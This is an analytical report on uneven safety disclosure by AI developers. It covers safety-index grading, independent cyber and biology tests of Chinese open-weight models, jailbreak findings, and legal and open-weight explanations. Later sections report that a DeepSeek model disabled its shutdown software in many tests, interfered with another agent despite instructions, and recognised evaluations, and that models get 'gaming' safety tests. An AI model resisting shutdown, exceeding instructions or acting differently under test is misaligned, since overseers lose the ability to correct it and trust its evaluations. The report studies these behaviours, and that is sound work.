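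Expert reviewers using their own judgment can recognise that a company has published ten weak tests and left out the important one, which a simple count would not show. But a single reviewer can change the result. If three reviewers grade an area and one lowers a company's grade by a full letter, the average drops by a third of a letter, enough to turn a D+ into a D. Publishing the range of grades without the reviewers' names would show how much they disagreed.

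xAI's row was out of date before the reviewers saw it. The institute used the Grok 4.1 card of November 2025, although xAI had published its Grok 4.20 card eight weeks before the evidence deadline. The newer card's sabotage audit and outside testers would have improved xAI's record on loss of control and outside testing, but the card still had no test of AI research, so the reviewers might have given the same grade.

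Google DeepMind benefited from a more generous approach. Much of the detail in its row comes from a report on Gemini 3 Pro, because the card for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refers readers to that report. This is reasonable when two models are similar, but readers have to trust that the old results still apply. Under SemiAnalysis's rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably get credit only for its own results.

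Another problem is that the institute gave Z.ai less credit than Meta for similar raw evidence. Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests the ability to find flaws in real software. Meta reported 43.5% for Muse Spark on the same test, though the set-ups may have differed. Meta got more credit because it explained what the score meant for risk, as part of its case that the model's cyber risk was moderate. Z.ai had presented its score as an ordinary benchmark result, so the institute recorded it but did not count it as risk assessment.

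Z.ai published even less about this kind of ability for its later GLM-5.2 model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Z.ai had reported no cyber benchmark results for the model.

### Why the grades moved between editions

The December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) described a substantial gap between the three leading companies and the next five. It attributed the gap partly to weak disclosure of risk assessments but reported promising signs that some of the five could narrow it. By the following July, only Meta had raised its overall grade, moving from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

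Several changes coincided with a change in the model assessed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) used Llama 4 for Meta and R1 for DeepSeek. In July 2026 the institute used Muse Spark and V4. Llama 4's card had no weapons scores, while Muse Spark's report was Meta's most detailed so far. R1 had a long safety report, but V4 had none. DeepSeek's grade may therefore have fallen only because of what the company chose to publish about V4, without any change in how it tests models.

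Judging the latest model is still the right choice. Users can't learn much about V4 from DeepSeek's old results, and a company shouldn't keep earning credit for a report it has stopped updating. But one model is a small sample, and a single good or bad document can raise or lower a company's rating by a full grade.

Of the 37 indicators in the 2026 edition, 35 came from the December edition. The two new ones, on serious incidents and military use, are in the current-harms area, so they can change a company's overall grade even if its dangerous-capability tests stay the same. This makes the fall in xAI's overall grade harder to interpret. Changes in the risk-assessment grade would be easier to compare, because the institute added no indicators there.

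The results also depend on which companies each study included. The index added Mistral only in 2026, so the company's F is not a decline from an earlier grade. It omits Moonshot, which reported automated attacks on Kimi K2 soon after the model's launch. SemiAnalysis included Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent and other companies missing from the index. The two studies' results can't be combined because SemiAnalysis counts releases and the index grades companies.

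### Ratings of frameworks and of openness

A company's safety framework and its model reports can point in opposite directions. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, rates the frameworks. The institute adopted its method of dividing them into four parts:

- how the company identifies risks
- how it analyses them and sets measurable thresholds
- how it reduces them
- who has authority over decisions

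The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence but left the grading to its own experts. Five of the nine companies had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

Ratings like these measure what companies promise, so they can miss when a company ignores its framework's clear thresholds or runs good tests without a framework. Meta loosened its rules on stopping development in 2026 as it began publishing far more test results, so a rating of its rules could fall while a rating of its reports rose.

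The index's reviewers criticised Meta for weakening its promise to pause and praised its work on threat models. They also complained that Meta had not disclosed its thresholds. That complaint is only partly fair, since the 2026 framework gives numbers for some tests.

Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D- for safety frameworks despite having none, only one step below xAI, which had published a framework and revised it several times. Reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for having safety teams and for signing general commitments, though one reviewer called the commitments "generic". DeepSeek and Mistral, which also had no framework, got an F. The safety frameworks grade therefore reflects other signs of good practice as well as written policy.

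The Stanford centre that examined Mistral's Medium 3 runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose about their models, including matters such as computing power. A developer that admits it has no risk thresholds scores higher on that question than one that says nothing. Users of the model would learn something from the admission, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers would have no reason to credit it as risk assessment.

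Even the institute's information-sharing area has little to do with capability tests. Its ten indicators include whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model), whether it signed the European code, and what positions it takes on new laws. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Meta got a D+ in this area soon after publishing its first Muse Spark report. A company can share a great deal about severe risks and still score badly because it disagrees with the institute's preferred policies.

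### Questionnaires, regulation and unchecked claims

Companies can also improve their record by answering the institute's questionnaire. Responding is itself an indicator, and the answers, including those to six questions on outside testing, also supply evidence for other areas. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the 2026 questionnaire, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. It was the first time xAI had failed to respond since the first edition.

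Rewarding answers makes sense because they become public and others can hold the company to them, but it also helps companies that have staff available to deal with an American non-profit. The effect is limited, since Z.ai answered and still got an F for risk assessment, the same grade as Alibaba, which didn't answer.

In the December edition, reviewers commended Chinese companies for practices that their government requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. These practices protect the public, but they don't show that a company has looked for severe risks on its own initiative. In 2026 the institute said that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflected Chinese regulation.

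To make the comparison fairer, the institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules, including a draft Shanghai standard. The draft lists deception, self-replication and help with biological and chemical weapons as dangerous abilities of large models, but it requires testing only for help with cyberattacks through malicious code, phishing, password cracking and similar methods. No binding national rule requires tests for such risks, so a company that gets an F in risk assessment may have met all its legal duties, though the grade still reflects how little it has told the public.

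All these measures depend mainly on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor safety practice from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. A company that made up its virology scores would get the same credit as one that measured them carefully, unless someone else tested the model.

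## Independent tests of models released with little or no reporting

Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June 2026. It published no safety framework for the model and no results on cyberattacks or refusals. At least six outside groups have since tested the model. Their results include much more about its hacking skills than Z.ai published, but little about whether it could help with biological weapons.

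### GLM-5.2's hacking skills

The most detailed comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, giving each model five attempts per task. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience in security. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

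The institute also ran both models on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and overall got about as far as Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

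UK AISI estimated from these results that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The estimate suggests how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with the skills that only closed models have today. But it is little help in predicting how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

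CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar result with different tasks. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It tested the model on 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges and on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall cyber ability similar to Opus 4.6's and well below that of the strongest American models.

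Irregular, the security company that also tested Meta's Muse Spark, found the same weakness in long attacks as the British institute had. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), GLM-5.2 solved some short tasks that required several steps and a change of approach after a first failure. It completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios and none of the open-ended research tasks on real targets. It often scouted the target or broke in, but couldn't complete the remaining steps. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all did better on the multi-stage scenarios.

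Two other security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, judged GLM-5.2 more favorably, finding it level with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Their findings are compatible with the other results, because a model can find a flaw without being able to carry out the rest of an attack.

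### Kimi K3 and the DeepSeek models

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July, so people could read the results before deciding whether to download the model. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models. It never reached the most serious stage of an ExploitBench attack, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

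The table combines the two institutes' results. "Estimated" marks a score that CAISI inferred from a sample of the challenges.

| Model | Capture-the-flag challenges (%) | ExploitBench (%) | The Last Ones, average step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6 | 57.2 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5 | 40.7 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4 | 38.1 | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | 32 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3 | 21.4 | 11 |
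| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32 (estimated) | – | – |

The most capable American models reached step 28.5 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint test and 21.4% two weeks earlier, so differences of two or three points mean little.

Kimi K3's most worrying result was completing all of The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, and actions that would have set off an alarm carried no penalty. The result therefore falls short of Meta's example of high risk, which requires attacking a realistic network without setting off an alarm, but a company with a framework like Meta's would have had to explain why its model was not high risk.

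A success rate of one in ten also gives less protection than it seems, because an attacker can try again. If the rate is right, an attacker who tries seven times has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts with open-weight models can be cheap. UK AISI put the cost of one long run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro, though V4-Pro was the weakest of the three.

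The American centre had tested V4-Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) concluded that it trailed the best American models by about eight months. To combine results from many tests, the centre treats models like students sitting an exam. It assumes that the chance of a model solving a task depends only on the model's ability, *a*, and the task's difficulty, *d*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *a*))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On a points scale, the estimated abilities were 800 for V4-Pro, 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. If V4-Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93% of the time. The centre also used this method to estimate V4-Pro's capture-the-flag score without running every challenge.

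The eight-month estimate covers mathematics, science, software and abstract reasoning as well as cybersecurity, so it doesn't contradict the British institute's shorter estimate for cybersecurity alone. It is harder to reconcile with DeepSeek's own results, which put V4-Pro level with models only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any scores and included some non-public ones that DeepSeek could not have trained on. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published science scores, so a basic error in its set-up is unlikely. CAISI may still have got weaker performance from V4-Pro than DeepSeek did on tasks where the model uses tools, because those results depend more on the supporting software.

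For earlier models, outside testers supplied cyber scores that the developers' safety reporting had lacked. DeepSeek's safety report on R1 covered refusals and jailbreaks but did not measure hacking skill. In December 2025 CAISI published these figures beside its results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking:

| Model | Cybench (%) | CVE-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
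| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 update | 35.5 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 40.0 | 50.5 |
| gpt-oss | 49.5 | 42.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5 | 73.5 | 65.6 |

R1 was weak at hacking at launch, but its Cybench score doubled with an update that DeepSeek presented as a new version of the same model. A single safety report on "R1" could not have covered both versions.

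### The gap in biology

SaferAI, the non-profit that rates companies' safety frameworks, tested GLM-5.2 on biology as well as cybersecurity. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites TechCrunch, reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both areas. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.5 "High" in biology and chemistry, and Anthropic had decided that Opus 4.7 needed strong safeguards. GLM-5.2 could plausibly have needed the same precautions.

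The news coverage doesn't include scores, a human baseline or a description of the biology tasks, so readers can't tell how much a novice would gain from GLM-5.2. The cybersecurity comparison is also incomplete, because Opus 4.7 refused so many tasks that SaferAI could not finish that benchmark on it.

The government institutes' tests have not made up for the developers' lack of reporting. UK AISI tested only cyber skills and warned against drawing conclusions about other areas. CAISI put sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2 and measured whether it answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct. A model that confidently gave wrong instructions would look as dangerous on that test as one that gave correct ones. Governments have good reasons not to publish which biological questions a downloadable model gets right, and either institute may know more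 than it has released.

### What outsiders found about refusals

GLM-5.2's refusals of cyberattack requests depended on how testers framed them. CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests, and the model refused most of them, even when testers added a public jailbreak. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building a working attack with no stated victim. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyber or biology tasks.

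In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Public jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. A developer could have included all of these results, good and bad, in a model card. These results matter most for people who use GLM-5.2 through a chat service or build products with it.

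FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, found weak safeguards in DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It also found hundreds of jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked across many kinds of request, according to The Next Web. Weak refusals are therefore not limited to Chinese or open-weight models.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) scores nine developers, including Mistral, on the four risks in the European code of practice. The table shows the overall scores and the scores for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A higher score means a safer result.

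| Developer | Overall | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 73.5 | 85.7 |
| OpenAI | 67.5 | 82.4 |
| xAI | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| Z.ai | 59.3 | 62.8 |
| Google | 50.9 | 60.9 |
| Alibaba | 48.3 | 53.6 |
| Meta | 33.9 | 37.5 |
| DeepSeek | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Mistral | 17.9 | 9.4 |

The benchmarks behind these scores include requests for help with cyberattacks, requests for harmful political content, and multiple-choice questions about whether the model wants power or would side with other AI systems against people. They measure refusals and stated attitudes, so Mistral's low score means its models comply with many harmful requests. This fits Enkrypt AI's 2025 findings on the Pixtral models. The score doesn't show which company's models know more about weapons, but Anthropic's probably know more than Mistral's.

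The ranking also differs sharply from one based on the quality of the developers' reports. Z.ai published almost nothing about severe risks but scored far above Meta, which published long reports on Muse Spark. Some of the difference may come from which Meta model the researchers tested. But how thoroughly a company reports on a model doesn't determine how often the model refuses.

For what Mistral's Large 4 can do, the nearest thing to an outside assessment is still Artificial Analysis's cyber index.

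### Fangcun's tests of how a DeepSeek model behaves

In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for loss of control. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes 34 evaluations of whether the model would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. These evaluations test the model's propensities when it runs as an agent, not its abilities.

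In the clearest result, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after being warned that it was about to be shut down. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. Fangcun's researchers attributed the behaviour to a drive to finish the job. The sharp fall supports them, since a model determined to survive would presumably have ignored the instruction more often. Anyone building agents with the model could easily add such an instruction as a precaution, but they would first have to know about the problem.

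In another test, the model stopped a second AI agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere with it. The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including ones on blackmail and access to dangerous tools. DeepSeek's V4 paper had no safety section, so Fangcun's comparison is among the few public signs that DeepSeek's models have become safer in these respects.

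Fangcun used DeepSeek's public interface and received no funding, free computing or private access from the company. It ran the tests between 4 and 25 October, but DeepSeek did not release this version until 17 October. Fangcun presumably tested older versions before then, which would leave little more than a week for the new one.

### Chinese models that recognise tests

Fangcun also found that V4.1 Flash often showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research laboratory's finding that Chinese models' awareness of tests had risen within a few months from almost nothing to near the level of American models. For example, the reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a remark that the test scenario was probably fictional.

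Test awareness casts more doubt on some findings than others. If V4.1 Flash behaves better when it suspects a test, 39% understates how often it would disable the software in ordinary use. The figure could also be too high, because a model that treats the scenario as fictional may disable the software more readily. GLM-5.2's failures in long attacks are less open to this doubt, because the model made real progress before it stalled and two testers with different tasks saw the same pattern. If it were hiding its ability, it would have had to stop at a similar point in both sets of tasks.

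Testers can investigate a model with open weights by reading all of its reasoning, changing its training and examining what happens inside it. Fangcun could not fully do any of these through a public interface. Chinese officials know about the problem. The government's latest safety framework lists deceiving evaluators and concealing capabilities among the risks of advanced models, according to The Indian Express.

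### The Chinese testing programmes

Chinese institutions have built their own testing programmes, and some cover severe risks that the country's developers leave out. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds models, published its first report on frontier risks in July 2025. It tested models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each area it proposed a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for outcomes it considered unacceptable. It found no model past a red line, but could not rule out that most had passed the yellow line for biology and chemistry.

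A result like this would require safeguards under Anthropic's or Meta's rules, which call for them when a developer cannot rule out a dangerous level of ability. No Chinese developer has published a framework with such a rule, and the laboratory had no power to impose one.

The second report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, came out in February 2026. It used harder cyber scenarios and added tests of whether one language model can persuade another. It also looked at emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in other ways. But its five areas no longer include biology and chemistry, where the first report had left the most serious doubt, so it does not show whether newer Chinese models had crossed the yellow line in those fields. The laboratory may have judged the subject too sensitive to publish on or may have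 planned a separate study.

The laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, wrote the framework behind both reports. Concordia also runs a public monitoring platform that applies existing benchmarks to Chinese and foreign models and reports capability and safety separately. Researchers at a third body, Beijing-AISI, introduced *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) because they thought current tests covered too few risks and failed to detect the most advanced ones. Their benchmark covers seven basic areas of safety and others such as AI that controls physical machines.

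The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has closer ties to the state than these groups and has told the public less. It kept most results of its July 2025 test anonymous.

Together these programmes provide some of what a model card would. They choose the risks, run the tests and compare models from several developers under the same conditions, which a company's own card can't do as credibly. The Shanghai reports also propose thresholds. But the programmes don't cover each new model at launch, and they can't explain a developer's decision to release one. The Shanghai reports can show that a model came close to a warning line, but not whether its developer knew this or what the developer did in response.

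### Timing, effort and the testers' interests

Most outside tests come too late to influence a release. The American centre published its results three weeks after the public could download GLM-5.2 and five weeks after it could download Kimi K2 Thinking. Fangcun was still testing V4.1 Flash in the week after its release, when the model processed about 33.6 trillion tokens (the units of text that models read and write) on one popular platform.

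The tests of Kimi K3 show that a short gap between launching a service and releasing the weights is enough for a useful test, though the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the institutes to a selection of their cyber tasks. Z.ai went further with its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company judged the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls. This was the clearest sign so far that a Chinese developer would let a dangerous capability affect a release.

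Outside testers also put different amounts of effort into elicitation. UK AISI did not tune its methods to the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated their abilities. CAISI left the models' refusal training in place, which probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench because the model refused nothing there. But small choices can affect results. In CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Neither institute reports training a copy of a model in the dangerous subject, which Meta's framework requires for open-weight models. Both institutes' scores are therefore best read as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

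Testers also concentrate on the models that attract the most attention. The British institute chose GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro because they were candidates for the best open-weight model at hacking, which was a sensible use of limited staff. A developer whose model is slightly less capable, or just less famous, may get no outside test. Findings also go out of date quickly. In late 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that restrictions on chips and on copying from American models might widen the general gap between Chinese and Western models to nine months.

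Many of the testers have something to gain from what they find. CAISI, the American centre, is part of the Department of Commerce. According to its announcement, its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models compared their cost and popularity with those of American models and warned of risks to national security. CAISI also measures how often Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions, which matters to some users but is unrelated to weapons. Irregular, Graphistry and Semgrep sell security services, and Irregular has tested models for OpenAI and Meta, which compete with Z.ai. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argues that companies should not release dangerous capabilities openly. Clem Delangue runs Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, and points out that his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

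Politicians use the results too. In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which cost American taxpayers billions of dollars to remove from US networks. It warned that the models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. This concern is reasonable because models can recognise when they are being tested, but the same argument can also be used to dismiss any favourable result, and the committee wants the United States to build its own alternative.

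These interests are a reason to check the findings against each other, and those on GLM-5.2 hold up well. The American centre, the British institute and Irregular used different tasks, and all three placed the model's skill on shorter tasks close to that of Opus 4.6. The American centre also published results that favoured Z.ai, including that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking attempts better than other open-weight models. No second tester has yet published a comparable check on SaferAI's biology result.

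## Why reporting stayed uneven

Z.ai and Moonshot released models only a few months behind the leaders at hacking, yet they told the public much less about severe risks than Meta or xAI did. Companies and observers have offered explanations including the law, open weights, distance from the leading models, each company's beliefs and budget, and outside pressure. Each would produce a different pattern of reporting, so they can be roughly tested against the developers' records.

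### State disclosure laws

If the law is the main cause of uneven reporting, companies should publish more once a law applies to them, and more than companies it doesn't cover. The most important American law is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted on 29 September 2025. The law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), gives the start date as 1 January 2026 and the maximum penalty as $1 million. Orrick expects the law to apply only to the largest developers of the most advanced models.

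*California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| What the developer must do | Which developers | When |
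|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large | Review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification |
| Publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | By the time of release |
| Publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers | Large | By the time of release |
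| Send the state a confidential summary of risks from using its models internally | Large | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery |

A developer can meet the law's publication duties with a model card. The law also covers open-weight models, because it counts letting others copy or modify a model as a form of release. But a large developer has to publish only summaries of its assessments. The law doesn't list any tests or require scores, human baselines or elicitation details, so a company could comply with a few paragraphs that would earn very few points under STREAM.

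SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives readers more reason to trust what companies publish, though it could encourage a cautious company to say less.

One definition closes a loophole that McCaslin and colleagues worried about. A developer can disregard the risk from information already public in much the same form only if it comes from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so a company can't dismiss a danger just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answers.

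SB 53 clearly influenced xAI, which updated its framework to comply two days before the law took effect. But the company had published its first model card before California enacted the law. Its first card after the law took effect, for Grok 4.20, gave less detail about filters than the previous one. The updated December framework is also vague about publication. xAI wrote that it "may" publish several kinds of information, including benchmark results that it would share with "relevant audiences".

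Meta's case is harder to judge. Its April 2026 framework resembles SB 53 in several places. Meta uses the same 10^26-operation figure as one of its triggers, promises to explain redactions where it can, and plans to give authorities summaries of the risks from internal use where appropriate. The Future of Life Institute linked the new and updated frameworks from Meta, xAI and the three leaders to approaching American and European deadlines. But when Meta announced its framework, it gave other reasons, saying that more capable models need stronger protections and that it wanted to show people what it had tested and where its tests fell short.

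It isn't clear that SB 53 covers Muse Spark. According to Fortune (2026), Meta claimed that it could now match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the computing power, but that doesn't show whether the total used for Muse Spark was above the law's threshold. Even if the law does apply, it required only summaries, while Meta published more than 150 pages. The law could therefore explain why Meta published a report, but not why it was so long.

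The law's definitions don't limit it to American companies, but Mistral's Large 4 probably falls below the computing threshold. At the rate assumed earlier for Mistral's chips, the company would have needed about ten months of continuous training to reach 10^26 operations. Alibaba easily passes the revenue test, so its status under the law also depends on computing power. Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, writes that Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, which makes their models less likely to reach the threshold. If one did, California might still struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no assets in the state.

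The state's lawmakers recognised part of this gap, writing in the act that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so it could have affected the reports described here only if companies prepared for it early.

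Differences in law are consistent with the broad divide in reporting between American developers and the rest. Mistral reports mainly to a European regulator, and Chinese rules mostly concern chatbot output. But the divide predates California's SB 53, since Meta ran its uplift studies in 2024, when no American law required them.

### Open weights

A company can respond to a bad test result on a closed model by adding a filter or banning users. Once it has released a model's weights, publishing such a result would mostly embarrass the company and alert attackers. If this explains the uneven reporting, developers will publish less about their open models than about their closed ones.

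Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* described the underlying problem when Llama was still Meta's main model. It cited a study that had removed Llama 2's safety training for $200, and noted that people could download copies that already had the refusals removed. The article acknowledged that users could also jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but said the developers of those models could fix the weakness and cut off the attackers.

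Meta's change between 2025 and 2026 fits this explanation well. It disclosed little about the open Llama 4 and a great deal about Muse Spark, which it kept closed at launch. Mistral and most of the Chinese developers fit too, since they release open weights and publish few results on severe risks.

Whether a model's weights were open explains only some of the differences in reporting. Llama 3.1 was open, and Meta published two uplift studies on it. Reflection AI's report on its open-weight Beam also covers the main severe risks. xAI kept Grok 4's weights private, which made it easier to respond to bad results, but it released the model without a model card and had disclosed no safety tests for earlier versions.

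Meta's Muse Glimmer, the small open-weight model it released in August 2026, is another useful case. A copy of its model card, Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, includes these results for biology and chemistry:

| Test | Muse Glimmer (%) | Kimi K3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 37.0 | 48.0 |
| Human pathogens | 52.3 | 59.6 |
| Molecular biology | 41.5 | 58.9 |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2 | 81.9 |
| WMDP biology | 86.5 | 89.1 |
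| WMDP chemistry | 75.2 | 84.2 |

Meta wrote that its framework didn't apply to Muse Glimmer, because the model was generally less capable than Muse Spark, but that it had assessed the model anyway as a precaution. Meta rated the chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. It inferred the same rating for cyberattacks and loss of control from Muse Spark's results, without reporting new tests. That inference is weaker for an open model, since Meta hadn't checked how much Muse Spark would improve if someone retrained it for hacking.

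Meta published dangerous-capability scores for Muse Glimmer even though the model's weights are open. But the scores were reassuring, at least compared with those of larger open models, so Meta risked little by publishing them. Open weights might still discourage companies from publishing alarming results.

Meta's release of an open-weight version of Muse Spark on 15 October 2026, reported in CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*, is a better test of the open-weights explanation. Meta's case for releasing Muse Spark in April relied on refusals, filters and monitoring, which users of the open version can remove or avoid. Meta may have changed the model before the open release, for example by removing dangerous knowledge. Its framework gives a move from closed to open release as an example of when it would update a model's report, so a detailed update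 would be strong evidence against the explanation. CNA's short article mentions no update, but that is only weak evidence that Meta didn't publish one.

Mistral told Axios that the Future of Life Institute's approach penalises open models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). It argued that businesses using its models can add the safety controls they need, and that "open, independently scrutinized models" prevent a handful of companies from deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone.

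This is a reasonable argument for releasing weights, but not for Mistral keeping its own test results private. A business choosing its controls would benefit from knowing what the model can do. Independent scrutiny protects the public only if somebody carries it out, which has barely happened for Large 4.

Open-weight developers can also act on a bad result if they get it early enough, as Z.ai did when it delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

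### Distance from the leading models

A developer whose model is well behind the best may reasonably think the model adds no new risk. If that is why some companies report less, they can be expected to publish more as they catch up.

A company that trails the leading developers can decide not to report without breaking several of the main promises and rules. The voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then available. Meta's first framework covered models that Meta expected to match or exceed the most advanced ones. Under the European code, a company doesn't have to publish anything about a model that is as safe as a suitable reference model.

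Meta's record fits this explanation better than the one based on openness. Llama 3.1 was competitive in 2024, at least on the exploit challenges where it beat GPT-4 Turbo, and Meta published detailed studies of it. Llama 4 had fallen behind, and its model card had little detail. Meta's reporting improved with Muse Spark. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark 52 points on its general index, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick, and judged that Meta had closed the gap in a single release.

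xAI's record fits poorly. By its own account, Grok 4 significantly exceeded the expert baselines in biology, so xAI could hardly have claimed that the model was too weak to need a report at launch.

The Chinese developers' position has also become harder to justify on these grounds, now that government testers estimate that their leading models are only about four to eight months behind. A lag of eight months would place DeepSeek's V4-Pro roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as "High" in biology and chemistry. V4-Pro might have been weaker in biology, but the gap is too small for DeepSeek to assume its model was harmless.

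The comparison also leaves out safeguards. OpenAI offered GPT-5 behind filters and could ban people who misused it. If DeepSeek released the open weights of an equally capable model, an attacker could use it without those restrictions. A model can therefore create a new risk even if it isn't the most capable one.

A company also cannot know that it adds no risk unless it runs some tests. Meta ran them for Muse Glimmer, and xAI used its Cybench score to argue that Grok 4.20 was no more dangerous than its rivals. Both arguments have the weakness that McCaslin and colleagues described, but readers can at least examine the figures. DeepSeek and Mistral have published no comparable argument about risk, though DeepSeek has advertised how close its models are to the best in reasoning, and Mistral has done the same for cybersecurity.

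### Beliefs, safety staff and cost

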